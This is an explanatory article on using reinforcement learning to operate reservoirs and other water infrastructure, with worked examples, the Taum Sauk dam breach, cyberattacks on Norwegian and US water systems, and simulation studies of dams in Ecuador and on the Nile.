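# Reinforcement learning in reservoir control and other critical infrastructure: hazards, safety assurance and cost manipulation

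## How a reservoir is operated and what a learned controller changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that score best. Researchers have applied the method to dams, drinking-water networks, cooling plant and other physical systems, so far mostly in computer models. On real equipment of this kind, a bad decision can flood a town or leave it without water, so learning by trial and error is itself a problem. Dams are a good first example because their basic physics can be written on one line, and because people have long run them by written rules with which a learned controller can be compared.

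### The water balance

A reservoir is the lake behind a dam, and the person running it controls one main thing, the amount of water that leaves. The rest is bookkeeping:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + Q_t - R_t - E_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the water in storage on day $t$, $Q_t$ the inflow from rain, rivers and snowmelt, $R_t$ the release and $E_t$ the losses, mainly evaporation. Engineers call this equation the water balance. *Nested Algorithms for Optimal Reservoir Operation* (Delipetrev, 2016) uses it in this form for a reservoir in Macedonia. This form doesn't limit storage to the reservoir's capacity. For its model of Folsom Reservoir in California, *Fill-and-Spill* (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024) adds a term for spill, the water that leaves because the reservoir is full.

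An invented reservoir holds at most 100 million cubic metres, and the river below it can carry 20 million a day past a town without flooding it. During a three-day storm, the operator releases 20 million a day and the lake loses another 1 million a day. The table shows the same storm twice, once with the lake full at the start and once with it holding only 45 million (all figures in millions of cubic metres).

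| Day | Inflow | Full at start: spill | Full at start: flow past the town | 45 at start: storage at day's end | 45 at start: flow past the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9 | 29 | 54 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 39 | 59 | 93 | 20 |
| 3 | 25 | 4 | 24 | 97 | 20 |

On the second day the full reservoir would have to hold 100 + 60 − 20 − 1 = 139, so 39 spills, and the town gets nearly three times the flow its river can carry. The half-empty reservoir absorbs the storm that the full one passes on almost unchanged.

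With an ordinary inflow of 5 a day and the largest safe release, storage falls by 16 a day, so lowering it from 100 to 45 to make room for the storm takes four days. The operator would need to rely on a forecast made four days ahead, and if the storm missed, more than half of the stored water would be gone. Folsom's operators have much the same difficulty at full scale. The reservoir holds 966 thousand acre-feet (1.19 cubic kilometres), and in the wet season they keep up to about 575 thousand of that empty. The river below can safely take 130,000 cubic feet per second, which is about 258 thousand acre-feet a day, so clearing that space takes more than two days even with nothing flowing in.

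### Who decides, and by what rule

Operators want a reservoir empty for flood protection but full for water supply. A full reservoir usually suits hydropower too, because each cubic metre yields more energy the higher the water stands above the turbines. Life in the river needs enough flow in dry months, at a tolerable temperature. Sauret (2021), in *How water management works, all day, every day*, interviewed staff of the US Army Corps of Engineers in Pittsburgh, who choose between gates at different depths to send cooler water downstream. Parts of one river there once reached 100 to 105 degrees Fahrenheit, when its aquatic life could tolerate perhaps 89.

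Operators conventionally settle these claims with a rule curve, which sets a target water level for each time of year and the releases to make when the water is above or below it. A typical flood-control curve keeps the target low through the wet months and raises it as the rain eases. According to *Frameworks for amending reservoir water management* (2013), most reservoirs follow curves that engineers fixed when they planned the dam, traditionally by testing candidate curves against the floods on record. The resulting chart is simple enough for the public to read, but it generally doesn't account for differences between years, so the reservoir keeps as much space empty for floods in a dry winter as in a wet one.

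People still decide each day how much water to release. The Corps owns more than 700 dams, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, and Corps district offices run each one under a manual that covers releases. In Pittsburgh, someone is on duty every day for a system of 16 reservoirs. Under the federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw, district commanders normally draw up the plans and division commanders approve them. Any revision that changes the release plan needs a public meeting, and the Corps must explain the proposal at least 30 days beforehand.

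Forecasts have entered this system slowly. Under a 2016 Corps rule, staff may plan with forecasts, but operators are to base releases on observed conditions as far as practicable. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) describes the first manual to relax this, which the Corps approved for Lake Mendocino in California in October 2025. It gives the water manager discretion over a band of storage that the old plan would have kept empty in winter. Managers there need three to five days' warning of a big storm, because releasing the extra water takes two days and the water takes another one to three to pass the flood-prone town of Guerneville. The Corps began the research behind this in 2015 and had put $93.4 million into the programme by 2026. Letting a learned policy decide the releases would be a much larger step than giving a human manager this discretion at one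 lake.

If the release decisions are wrong, the dam's last protection is its spillway, a channel that carries surplus water past the structure. Without enough spillway capacity, the lake pours over the top, and an earth dam can rarely withstand much overtopping. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Flood Overtopping Failure of Dams and Levees* (2019) cites a 1985 survey in which overtopping accounted for 34 per cent of all dam failures. Folsom's spillway gates can pass 567,000 cubic feet per second, more than four times what the river below can safely carry, so opening them fully could save the dam but flood Sacramento.

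Some spillways are plain overflow lips that no operator or program can hold shut, while others have gates. The Bureau warns that gates can lose power or jam, that staff may be unable to reach the controls, and that an operator may delay opening the gates to spare people downstream. A learned controller with authority over the gates would take over decisions like this last one, which weigh one harm against another. Where the Corps sets the rules for somebody else's dam, those rules must let the owner depart from them briefly in an emergency to protect the dam. A learned policy has no such exception unless its designers build one.

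### The reservoir as a learning problem

Researchers usually write the task down as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a cost for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether that holds depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. Storage alone is not enough, because ground already soaked by a week of rain sends more of the next storm into the lake. In *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and colleagues (2020) defined the state for Bansagar Dam in India as the water level and the rainfall of the preceding days, and the action as the amount of water to release. A policy is any rule that turns a state into an action, so a rule curve is already a policy, with the calendar and the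 lake level as its state.

The cost function combines the reservoir's competing purposes. Wang and colleagues used a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed, based on potential rice and wheat harvests, hydropower and flood damage. Their damage formula rises with the 170th power of the water level, so a level one per cent higher, about 3.4 metres near the top of this lake, means more than five times the damage. That curve must largely determine how much spare room the learned policy keeps, and the team lists a more realistic one as future work.

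Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe how engineers usually choose the penalties and bonuses used to train a controller. An engineer sets a large penalty on floods, a bonus on power and a small penalty on each day of unmet irrigation demand, trains the controller, and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. They object that this process is half blind and leaves engineers guessing at trade-offs that a government should decide. At a Corps dam, by contrast, a change to the release plan goes through a public meeting. Someone who falsifies the single number that combines the penalties and bonuses can also teach the controller a harmful policy. Researchers have worked out such an attack for a model hydroelectric reservoir with only three water levels.

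Today's release affects next month's supply, so the controller has to add up costs over time. It normally discounts them, multiplying a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With daily decisions and $\gamma = 0.9$, a water shortage that will cost 100 in 90 days counts today as less than 0.01, so the controller will in effect ignore it. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value in the Bansagar study, it counts as 91.

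The Q-value of an action is its total discounted cost, on the assumption that every later action is the best available:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

In words, this is the expected cost of the present step plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in whatever state $s'$ comes next, averaged over the possible next states. Anyone who has the Q-values has the best policy, which is to take the action with the lowest one. The difficulty lies in $P$, the transition probabilities, which for a river nobody knows exactly. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. After each step it moves its old estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

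$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far. (With rewards in place of costs, the minimum becomes a maximum.)

Suppose the lake is full and the controller can hold the water or release it. After a dry spell its estimates are 10 for holding and 14 for releasing, which wastes water, so it holds. A storm comes, the lake spills, the flood costs 50, and the lake is still full the next day. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate for holding is

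$$10 + 0.5 \times (50 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10) = 34.5$$

Releasing, at 14, now has the lower estimated cost, so one storm has reversed the policy. If the controller then tries holding again on calm days, when holding incurs no cost and the lake stays full, the estimate for holding falls to 23.6, 18.1, 15.3 and then 13.97. After four calm days the controller goes back to holding. A smaller learning rate would average over more experience, but the controller would need far more of it, and big floods are rare.

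### Why water researchers turned to it

The older method is dynamic programming, which divides storage and releases into steps and works backwards from the end of the planning period, computing the best action for every state. This works well for one reservoir, but the number of combinations to check grows exponentially as reservoirs are added, a problem known as the "curse of dimensionality". If each reservoir has 20 storage levels and 10 release settings, one reservoir gives 200 combinations per time step and five linked reservoirs give 320 billion. Delipetrev also describes a "curse of modelling", the need for an explicit model of every part of the water system before the calculation can start.

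Q-learning avoids part of both problems because it updates only the states it visits and needs no table of probabilities. Water researchers took up reinforcement learning in the 1990s. *Stochastic optimization of multireservoir systems via reinforcement learning* (Lee and Labadie, 2007) compared Q-learning with two forms of dynamic programming on a pair of reservoirs in South Korea, and Q-learning performed better. Delipetrev trained on weekly Macedonian records from 1951 to 1995 and tested on the following ten years. Reinforcement learning came closer than stochastic dynamic programming to a schedule computed with all the inflows known in advance, but it needed a good deal of tuning.

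Later work, including the Folsom study, replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, which can handle continuous water levels and releases. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi conclude from a single reservoir that such methods can overcome both curses. As recently as October 2026, *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* tested scaling up on five linked reservoirs, fewer than the 16 that the duty officer in Pittsburgh has.

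### Where a policy gets its experience

Most of these controllers learn in a simulator, a computer model of the reservoir that can run through centuries of weather overnight without endangering anyone. The policy gets no experience of anything the simulator leaves out. In *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026), the reservoir network's rainfall is drawn afresh at random at each step, with no seasons or week-long storms. The model in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026) resets any water level above the maximum to the maximum, so the excess water disappears, and its costs come from burning fuel and cutting off electricity customers. That is a fair simplification for a study of electricity costs, but a policy from this model would have no reason to avoid the flood in the table above, other than the lost power.

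Offline reinforcement learning uses stored operating records. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) describes an early method that needs only records of the state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The data are real, but they cover only what operators have done. Operators who follow a rule curve seldom keep a reservoir high in flood season, so their records contain little about what happens when they do.

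The remaining possibility is for the controller to learn on the live system. The proof that Q-learning finds the right values assumes that the controller keeps trying every action in every state and stores its Q-values in a table, not in a neural network. At a real dam, trying every action would include shutting the gates on a full lake with a storm on the way.

A learned policy is usually trained in a simulator, because nobody would allow it to learn by trial and error on a real dam. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between its performance in the simulator and its performance on the real system. Distribution shift means that a policy operates in conditions unlike those it was trained on, which can happen even when the simulator is perfect, for instance if the climate becomes wetter. In what looks like a small example from the Bansagar study, one algorithm trained on recorded inflows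 from 2012 to 2018 did poorly on those of 2019. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had fitted the training years too closely.

Safety assurance means producing evidence, before and during use, that a system is acceptably safe. Good average results are weak evidence of that. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that learned policies for power systems perform strongly on average but are not guaranteed to meet their commitments in the worst case. At a dam the worst case matters most, and it may be a storm larger than any on record or an ordinary day when the lake-level gauge is wrong.

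## Taum Sauk and Risevatnet: two dam control failures without machine learning

On the night of 13 December 2005, the level gauge at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in south-east Missouri, gave wrong readings, and before dawn the upper reservoir burst and its water ran down a mountainside. In April 2025, intruders took over the controls of Risevatnet, a small dam in western Norway, and fully opened a valve, with almost no effect on the river below. Neither event involved a learned policy, but a learned controller would depend on the same kinds of sensors, valves and networks, so it would be exposed to many of the same failures.

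### A lake that only pumps can fill

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant. At night, when the grid has spare power, it pumps water from a lower reservoir to one on a flattened hilltop, and by day the water runs back down through the same machines to generate electricity. In 2005 the upper reservoir covered 55 acres and held about 4,350 acre-feet (5.4 million cubic metres) behind a ring of piled rock topped by a ten-foot concrete wall. No river flows into it, so its only inflow is pumped water and rain. The designers therefore left out a spillway. They relied on automatic level controls to stop the pumps before the reservoir overflowed, according to the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the plant.

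For decades the owner, AmerenUE, had kept the water at least two feet below the lowest part of the wall. Over those years the rock settled, and the wall and its gauge sank with it, so when the gauge read 1,596 feet above sea level the water was actually at 1,595. In autumn 2004 the company lined the reservoir with a plastic membrane to stop leaks, installed instruments that showed true elevations, and kept filling to 1,596. The water now stood a foot higher than before and only a foot below the lowest point of the wall, which was at 1,597. The extra foot added a little over 1 per cent to the stored water.

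The new instruments were three pressure sensors near the bottom of the lake, inside plastic pipes. The control program calculated the water level by converting each sensor's pressure reading to a depth and adding the height at which the sensor was supposed to hang. Installers hung the pipes on steel cables fixed only at the top and bottom, because bolting the pipes to the concrete would have pierced the new liner. The fastenings failed, probably because the pumps' discharge kept shaking the pipes. The pipes then bowed sideways and pulled the sensors upwards.

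The sensors should have hung 97 feet below the low point of the wall, but they had risen by about 4 feet. On the last night they measured about 93.7 feet of water overhead, so the program calculated that the lake was 3.3 feet below the low point when it was actually 0.7 feet above it.

AmerenUE had known for weeks about problems with its water level readings. On 25 September the remnants of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall, which the plant superintendent called "Niagara Falls". Two days later, on a calm morning, he found the water within four inches of the top. Staff dropped one sensor from the average and added 0.4 feet to the reading from the other two. In early October they found that the sensor pipes had bent, realised that this made the readings too low, and set the pumps to stop two feet earlier. That would have been enough if the pipes had not moved further. The company had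 the materials for a proper repair by late November but could not book a diver, and planned to do the work in the spring. In the meantime, staff checked the level by eye once a week.

### The backup that sat above the wall

Two probes near the top of the wall were a separate safeguard, meant to stop the pumps if water touched them, whatever the pressure sensors showed. The table gives the relevant heights in feet above (+) or below (−) the lowest point of the wall.

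| Level | Feet from the low point |
|---|---|
| Estimated actual peak of the lake | +0.6 to +0.8 |
| Backup probes as found after the breach | +0.4 and +0.7 |
| Backup probes as first installed in 2004 | −1.0 and −0.8 |
| Normal full lake from late 2004 | −1.0 |
| Automatic shut-off from October 2005 | −3.0 |
| Display when the last pump stopped | −3.3 |

FERC also appointed three outside engineers to find the technical causes. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, point out that the wall was a foot higher beside the probes than at its lowest point, and that 33 of its panels were lower than the upper probe. They could not establish who had raised the probes or when. A company email from October 2005 suggests that staff chose the height so that ordinary waves would not trip the pumps. Missouri Highway Patrol investigators later concluded that employees had in effect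 disabled the alarms, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007). The Associated Press account in the Southeast Missourian, *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*, gave the motive as keeping the plant at full capacity.

Programmers had also weakened the backup. At first, either probe could stop the pumps. After some false trips, a contractor added a 60-second delay, and in February 2005 he changed the logic so that both probes had to be wet to stop the pumps. He could later only guess why that change covered the upper probes. FERC found no document explaining the change and no formal procedure for testing program changes.

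The lower probe was probably under water by the end. FERC's staff calculated that the original logic, in which either probe could trigger a shutdown after a ten-second delay, would have stopped the lake 3.6 inches lower. The top of the section that broke was about 0.4 to 0.5 feet above the wall's low point, so the water would have stopped roughly level with it. Water would still have poured over lower panels elsewhere, and nobody can say whether the dam would have held. Still, changing the logic to require both probes may have mattered nearly as much as the height of the probes.

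### The last six hours

At 11.20 p.m. on 13 December both pumps were running, yet the displayed level dropped by a foot and a half within a minute. At 11.40 it was only a little more than one foot higher than before the drop. Each pump could deliver about 3,000 cubic feet per second, so in 20 minutes the two could add 7.2 million cubic feet, enough to raise the level by 3 feet over 55 acres. The program stored the readings but raised no alarm when the rate of rise made no sense. FERC's staff thought such an alarm might have prompted an operator to investigate.

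Another gauge, on the pipe at the power station, could have revealed the error a day earlier. It was unreliable while the pumps ran, but with the pumps idle its readings had closely matched those of the lake sensors the previous winter. On the morning of 13 December, it showed a lake level 4.2 feet higher than the sensors did.

One pump shut down automatically at about 4.40 a.m. At 5.15 an operator at a distant control centre stopped the other by hand, following instructions to do so just before the automatic limit. The operator's screen showed the lake more than three feet below the top of the wall. Hendron and colleagues estimated that water had by then been flowing over the wall for about eight minutes. A person was in the loop, but their only reading of the water level came from the same displaced sensors.

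Water spilling over the wall eroded the rock at its foot. Sections of the wall gave way, and within minutes the gap was more than 650 feet wide. The flow peaked at about 273,000 cubic feet per second, roughly twice what the river below Folsom can safely carry. About 4,300 acre-feet (5.3 million cubic metres) left the reservoir in about 25 minutes. The plant's emergency plan had assumed that a breach would take three hours to form and that the peak flow would be one-ninth as large.

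The flood tore a state park superintendent's house off its foundations with his family inside. Rescuers found the superintendent clinging to a tree, and found his wife and three children, the youngest seven months old, an hour and a half later. The children were hospitalized in critical condition and recovered. Drivers on the road below climbed onto the roofs of their vehicles. The water scoured a strip of mountainside about 200 yards wide down to bedrock and wrecked the park's campground, which was almost empty on a December morning.

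Nobody died, though the warning system contributed little to that. The control centre noticed odd readings at 5.38, and a caller reported water on the highway at 5.41. AmerenUE told the National Weather Service at 6.20, and the service issued its first flood warning seven minutes later, more than an hour after the breach. The lower reservoir caught most of the flood because the plant had pumped water out of it overnight. In Lesterville, the next town, the river rose two feet and stayed within its banks.

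Hendron and colleagues blame the failure on the loose sensors and misplaced probes, but also on the one-foot margin, the near absence of visual checks and the lack of a spillway. They conclude that a spillway big enough to handle the flow from both pumps would have kept the dam from failing by overtopping. They compare it with Cabin Creek, a pumped-storage dam in Colorado of about the same age, which survived when its operators once overfilled it by pumping. They attribute its survival to cleaner, well-compacted rock and a gentler slope. Missouri's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, also investigated and concluded that delayed repairs to the instruments had caused the breach, according to the Southeast Missourian.

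### The same readings in front of a learned policy

The program at Taum Sauk was a very simple policy. Its state was the indicated lake level, and its rule was to pump until that level reached a limit. It did what its programmers intended, given the reading it received. The policies that Wang and colleagues trained for Bansagar Dam also take the lake level as part of their state, so a slipped sensor would give them the same kind of false reading. If the simulator always supplies the true level, a policy is not trained to handle a wrong one.

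A learned policy could do better if it also received the pumps' running times and recent level readings, and if its training included sensors that slip. It might then learn that the lake's level reading should not stay flat while two pumps are running. But an ordinary program could make the same comparison in a few lines of code, which engineers can check much more easily than a neural network.

Training a controller to maximize revenue would probably make the thin margin even thinner. A fuller upper lake holds more energy to sell, so a controller rewarded for sales will fill it to whatever limit its designers set. If the only penalty is for water above the wall, and the simulated sensors are exact, the best policy stops just short of the top. Such a simulator gives no reward for leaving a spare foot of wall, although at the real site that foot was the dam's only protection against errors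 nobody had thought of.

If the controller had kept learning at the site, the bad sensor readings would have distorted its costs as well. On mornings when the water stood inches from the top, it would have recorded a comfortable margin and a low cost, and Q-learning would have shifted its estimates in favour of repeating the same actions. An attacker who falsifies the cost signal produces this effect on purpose. Correctly placed probes would have stopped the pumps under either kind of controller, and an overflow spillway works without sensor readings.

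### Risevatnet: a stranger at the controls

On 7 April 2025, hackers took control of the Risevatnet dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours, according to Norwegian authorities' figures in a Reuters story carried by ArcticToday (*Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*). No one was injured. The release totalled about 7,200 cubic metres, while Taum Sauk lost more than 700 times as much in under half an hour.

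WaterISAC's *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025), a notice from the US water sector's security information centre, gives the flow at Risevatnet as 497 litres a second above the required minimum and cites officials who said the riverbed could take up to 20,000. Both numbers come from the Norwegian trade outlet Energiteknikk. The dam serves fish farming and does not feed the power grid. heise online's *Cyberattack* explains that the valve was small because its job was to keep a minimum flow in the river. It also says the attackers got in through a control panel that anyone could reach over the web and that had a weak password, an account that comes from Claroty, a company that sells security for industrial equipment.

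The owner, Breivika Eiendom, noticed the abnormal activity on the day of the incident and reported it to the national authorities on 10 April, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025). Water Power Magazine reports, citing the police unit Kripos, that a video of the incident appeared on Telegram the day it happened. A pro-Russian collective calling itself Z-Alliance claimed responsibility in April, according to The Record's *Norway police suspect pro-Russian hackers dam sabotage*. In August 2025, Beate Gangås, head of the police security service PST, publicly blamed pro-Russian actors, the first time Norway had officially linked the attack to Russia. She said that such groups did not necessarily want to cause damage and were showing what they could do, according to Euromaidan Press' *Norway's domestic intelligence suspects Russian trace in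 cyber sabotage of dam*. Her reported remarks do not name a Russian state agency.

A learned policy would have made little difference at Risevatnet, since an intruder who can command the valve directly can bypass whatever normally sets it. The valve's size protected the river because no command could have released much more than 500 litres a second, and it would limit a badly trained policy in the same way. Folsom's gates can pass more than four times what the river there can carry, so their size would not provide this protection against an intruder or a faulty policy.

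### Gates that stayed shut and pumps that stopped

Norway had already suffered a much more destructive dam failure in August 2023, with no intruder involved. During the storm Hans, a fault on the power grid stopped the turbines at Braskereidfoss, a station on the river Glomma, and the floodgates failed to open to let the water through. Part of the dam collapsed, and the plant did not produce power again until June 2026 (Sævold 2026, *Nesten tre år etter «Hans» er Braskereidfoss kraftverk tilbake i drift*). A learned policy that ordered the right release would also have failed there if the gates had not responded.

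Hackers have since reached many more water systems, mostly treatment plants and pumping stations. In March 2026, ransomware disabled the control system of the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, which serves about 80,000 people. Operators read the gauges by hand for 16 hours, and the supply was unaffected, according to the National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack*.

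A much wider campaign followed in late July. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* counts at least 30 targets in Minnesota alone over two days. The hackers targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves. Controllers of this type also ran the pumps at Taum Sauk. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped. The town drew on a storage tank and asked residents to save water, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) reports that some utilities elsewhere told customers to boil their water. Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water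 Infrastructure* (2026) reports that at least 12 states had been affected by mid-August. Groups linked to Iran were suspected, but the US government had not publicly blamed anyone by then.

Braham managed with a tank of stored water and staff who knew how to run a pump by hand. A learned policy doesn't remove the need for either, and it could make switching to manual control harder. Running one pump by hand is simple, but it would be harder to take over a set of linked reservoirs, perhaps during a storm, from a program whose decisions nobody can explain.

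Digi.no's *Cyberangrep på sokkelen har trolig lavere risiko enn du tror*, a Norwegian opinion piece from March 2026 about offshore oil platforms, argues that the danger from such attacks is overstated. It lists attacks on physical equipment and finds that their effects lasted hours or at most days. Russian hackers cut power to 225,000 Ukrainians in December 2015, for example, and the supply was back within six hours. The effects of the Bremanger attack are listed as lasting four hours. The piece argues that platforms have safety systems, isolated from other networks, that shut the plant down safely so that operators can then restart it locally.

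The record so far supports that view, and the isolated safety system is the kind of independent check that the operators of Taum Sauk thought they had. But the length of an outage is a poor measure of how serious a dam failure is, because released water can't be put back the way power can be restored. At Taum Sauk, the reservoir had emptied before the control centre noticed anything odd.

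## Simulated dams in Ecuador and on the Nile

In 2025 two research teams published learned policies for real river systems, one for a small hydropower plant in Ecuador and the other for four large dams on the Nile. Both teams worked entirely in computer models. The Ecuadorian policies earned more in simulation than the plant's operators had actually earned. On the Nile, an older search method beat all three learning algorithms the team tried.

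### A neural network in place of the river

The Baba plant stands on a tributary in the Guayas basin of western Ecuador. It has two 21-megawatt turbines and a reservoir that holds about 70 million cubic metres. Water from the turbines flows into another river and then into Daule-Peripa, a reservoir more than 70 times as large, where it drives a bigger power station. Operators can also send water to Daule-Peripa through a gated spillway. Excess water runs over a second, ungated spillway.

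Campo Carrera and Udias (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for complex hydropower management*, trained policies to set the turbines and the gate every hour. They used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that suits actions which vary smoothly, such as a gate opening. It trains two kinds of neural network. The actor is the policy itself, and it turns a state into a probability for each possible action. The critics estimate Q-values and correct them after each step, much as Q-learning does, and the actor then shifts its probabilities towards the actions with the best estimates. The "soft" part is a bonus for variety. The algorithm maximises

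$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \beta\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in hour $t$ and $H$ is the entropy of the policy $\pi$, a number that grows as the policy spreads its choices more evenly. The weight $\beta$ sets how much that variety is worth. Without the bonus, a learner can settle early on a tolerable habit and never try a better one. The algorithm also stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, which saves simulated time.

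The state consists of the water levels, the estimated inflow for the current hour, and the previous hour's turbine output and gate opening. It includes neither a forecast nor the date. An action is three numbers, a target output for each of the two turbines and an opening for the gate. The reward is the revenue from energy sold at Baba, plus an estimate of what the transferred water will earn at the larger station, minus penalties. The penalties apply when the lake rises above its maximum level, a turbine runs outside its proper range, turbines start and stop too often, or a lot of water goes over the free spillway.

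No gauge measures Baba's inflow, so the team calculated it from the change in storage and the measured outflows. Plant staff would have to do the same for a live policy, and a slipped level gauge like the one at Taum Sauk would then falsify two of the policy's inputs.

The simulator combines a water balance with a second neural network, which predicts the levels, flows and energy that follow from each action. Campo Carrera and Udias fitted this network to 70 per cent of the plant's hourly records from 2015 to 2024 and kept the rest for checking. When they gave it the operators' actual decisions, its hourly energy predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the recorded values, and its total was within 0.12 per cent of the recorded total. The policies trained in this simulator for 3.7 million to 17 million simulated hours, or roughly 420 to 1,900 years. The river flows used in training were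 a synthetic series for 1950 to 2015, generated by resampling to match the statistics of the recorded flows.

### What the policies earned

The team trained seven policies with different network sizes and settings and tested each one on the inflows of 2015 to 2024. The operators had earned $153.7 million in that decade, counting the estimated value of the transferred water. All seven policies earned more, by 7.0 per cent on average, and the best by 9.43 per cent, or about $14.5 million over the ten years. The policies reduced the highest flow over the free spillway, during a flood in April 2022, by 7 to 9 per cent. The table compares four of the policies with the historical record.

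| Policy | Gain over the operators | Peak flow over free spillway (m³/s) | Turbine starts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' record | – | 1,136 | 0.36 |
| M03 | 9.43% | 1,044 | 0.44 |
| M04 | 2.13% | 1,051 | 0.76 |
| M05 | 4.66% | 1,035 | 1.09 |
| M06 | 8.67% | 1,055 | 0.87 |

The two headline results, 9.43 per cent more revenue and 9 per cent less peak spill, come from different policies. M05 cut the peak most, but its revenue gain was half of M03's, and it started the turbines three times as often as the operators had. All seven policies cut the peak only modestly, probably because the lake is so small that a flow of 1,136 cubic metres per second would fill it from empty in 17 hours.

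These figures are less independent than "a decade-long validation period" suggests, because most of that decade's records had already been used to fit the simulator and the synthetic training flows imitate the same years. Reporting the best of seven policies on the test period also inflates the result slightly. Campo Carrera and Udias acknowledge that their network could diverge from the real system in conditions absent from its training data. The utility owns the records and shared them in confidence, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test.

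### Four dams and four scores

Ethiopia built the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Nile for electricity. Egypt, which depends on the High Aswan Dam downstream, fears that it will receive less water, and Sudan, with its large irrigation schemes, lies between them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models these two dams together with Roseires and Sennar in Sudan. Each month for 20 years (240 steps), a policy sets the percentage of water to release from each dam, based on the month and the storage in the four reservoirs.

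The reward here is four separate numbers, which measure Egypt's irrigation shortfall, Sudan's irrigation shortfall, how reliably the lake at Aswan stays above the minimum level for generating power, and how much electricity Ethiopia's dam generates. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and the task is to find many of them so that people can choose.

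The team compared sets of policies by their hypervolume, which is the size of the region between the policies' scores and a reference point that marks the lower bound on each objective. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area. For example, if three policies score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) and the reference point is (0, 0), each policy covers a rectangle from the reference point to its score. Together the rectangles cover 0.48, counting overlaps once, while the middle policy alone covers 0.36. Both good policies and differences between them therefore raise a set's score. With four objectives, the rectangles become four-dimensional boxes.

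The established method was evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search, or EMODPS. It represents the policy as a formula with adjustable numbers, tests many versions in the simulator, and creates new versions from the best ones. The reinforcement learning algorithms, GPI-LS, PCN and CapQL, were all designed to handle several objectives at once.

| Method | Hypervolume (EMODPS = 100%) | Policies found |
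|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% | 327 |
| GPI-LS | 68% | 41 |
| PCN | 10% | 51 |
| CapQL | 1% | 9 |

Osika and colleagues write that CapQL and PCN reached 10 to 11 per cent of EMODPS's hypervolume, but their table lists CapQL at 1 per cent. The raw hypervolumes, 2.03 million for CapQL and 221 million for EMODPS, match the table.

If every score shrinks by 9 per cent towards the reference point, a four-dimensional hypervolume falls to $0.91^4$, or about 69 per cent of what it was. GPI-LS's hypervolume of 68 per cent therefore doesn't mean 68 per cent as much water or power, and GPI-LS may have come closer to EMODPS than the figure suggests. Even calculated this way, CapQL's 1 per cent would correspond to scores that had shrunk by about two thirds.

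The learners also had less simulated experience. Each trained for 200,000 monthly steps, about 830 runs of the 20-year simulation, while EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations, or 24 times as much experience if each evaluation was one run. But Osika and colleagues set both budgets by when the results appeared to converge, so longer training might not have closed the performance gap. They attribute the gap to poor exploration and difficulty with scale. Repeated training runs of GPI-LS and PCN found different parts of the front, so no single run had searched it thoroughly.

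### Other dams, other yardsticks

The significance of a simulated gain depends on what the learned policy is compared with. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Reservoir Operation and Flood Risk Mitigation*, Sseguya and Jun (2025) compared three algorithms with the observed operation of the Soyang River Dam in South Korea, using daily data from 1993 to 2022. On days of high inflow, the learned policies kept more empty space in the reservoir than the operators had, and their peak releases were typically lower.

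Xiang, Guo and Sun (2026) also compared their policy, which received five-day inflow forecasts, with actual operation at the Three Gorges Reservoir in China over the flood seasons of 2010 to 2025. The policy kept an average of 36.8 per cent more storage free for floods, generated 5.49 per cent more electricity and spilled about 3.33 billion cubic metres less water.

In all of these cases, the historical record is a flawed baseline because operators may have held back or released water for reasons the reward omits, such as a request from a town downstream or a gate repair. The simulated policy is not subject to these constraints, which may explain some of its advantage.

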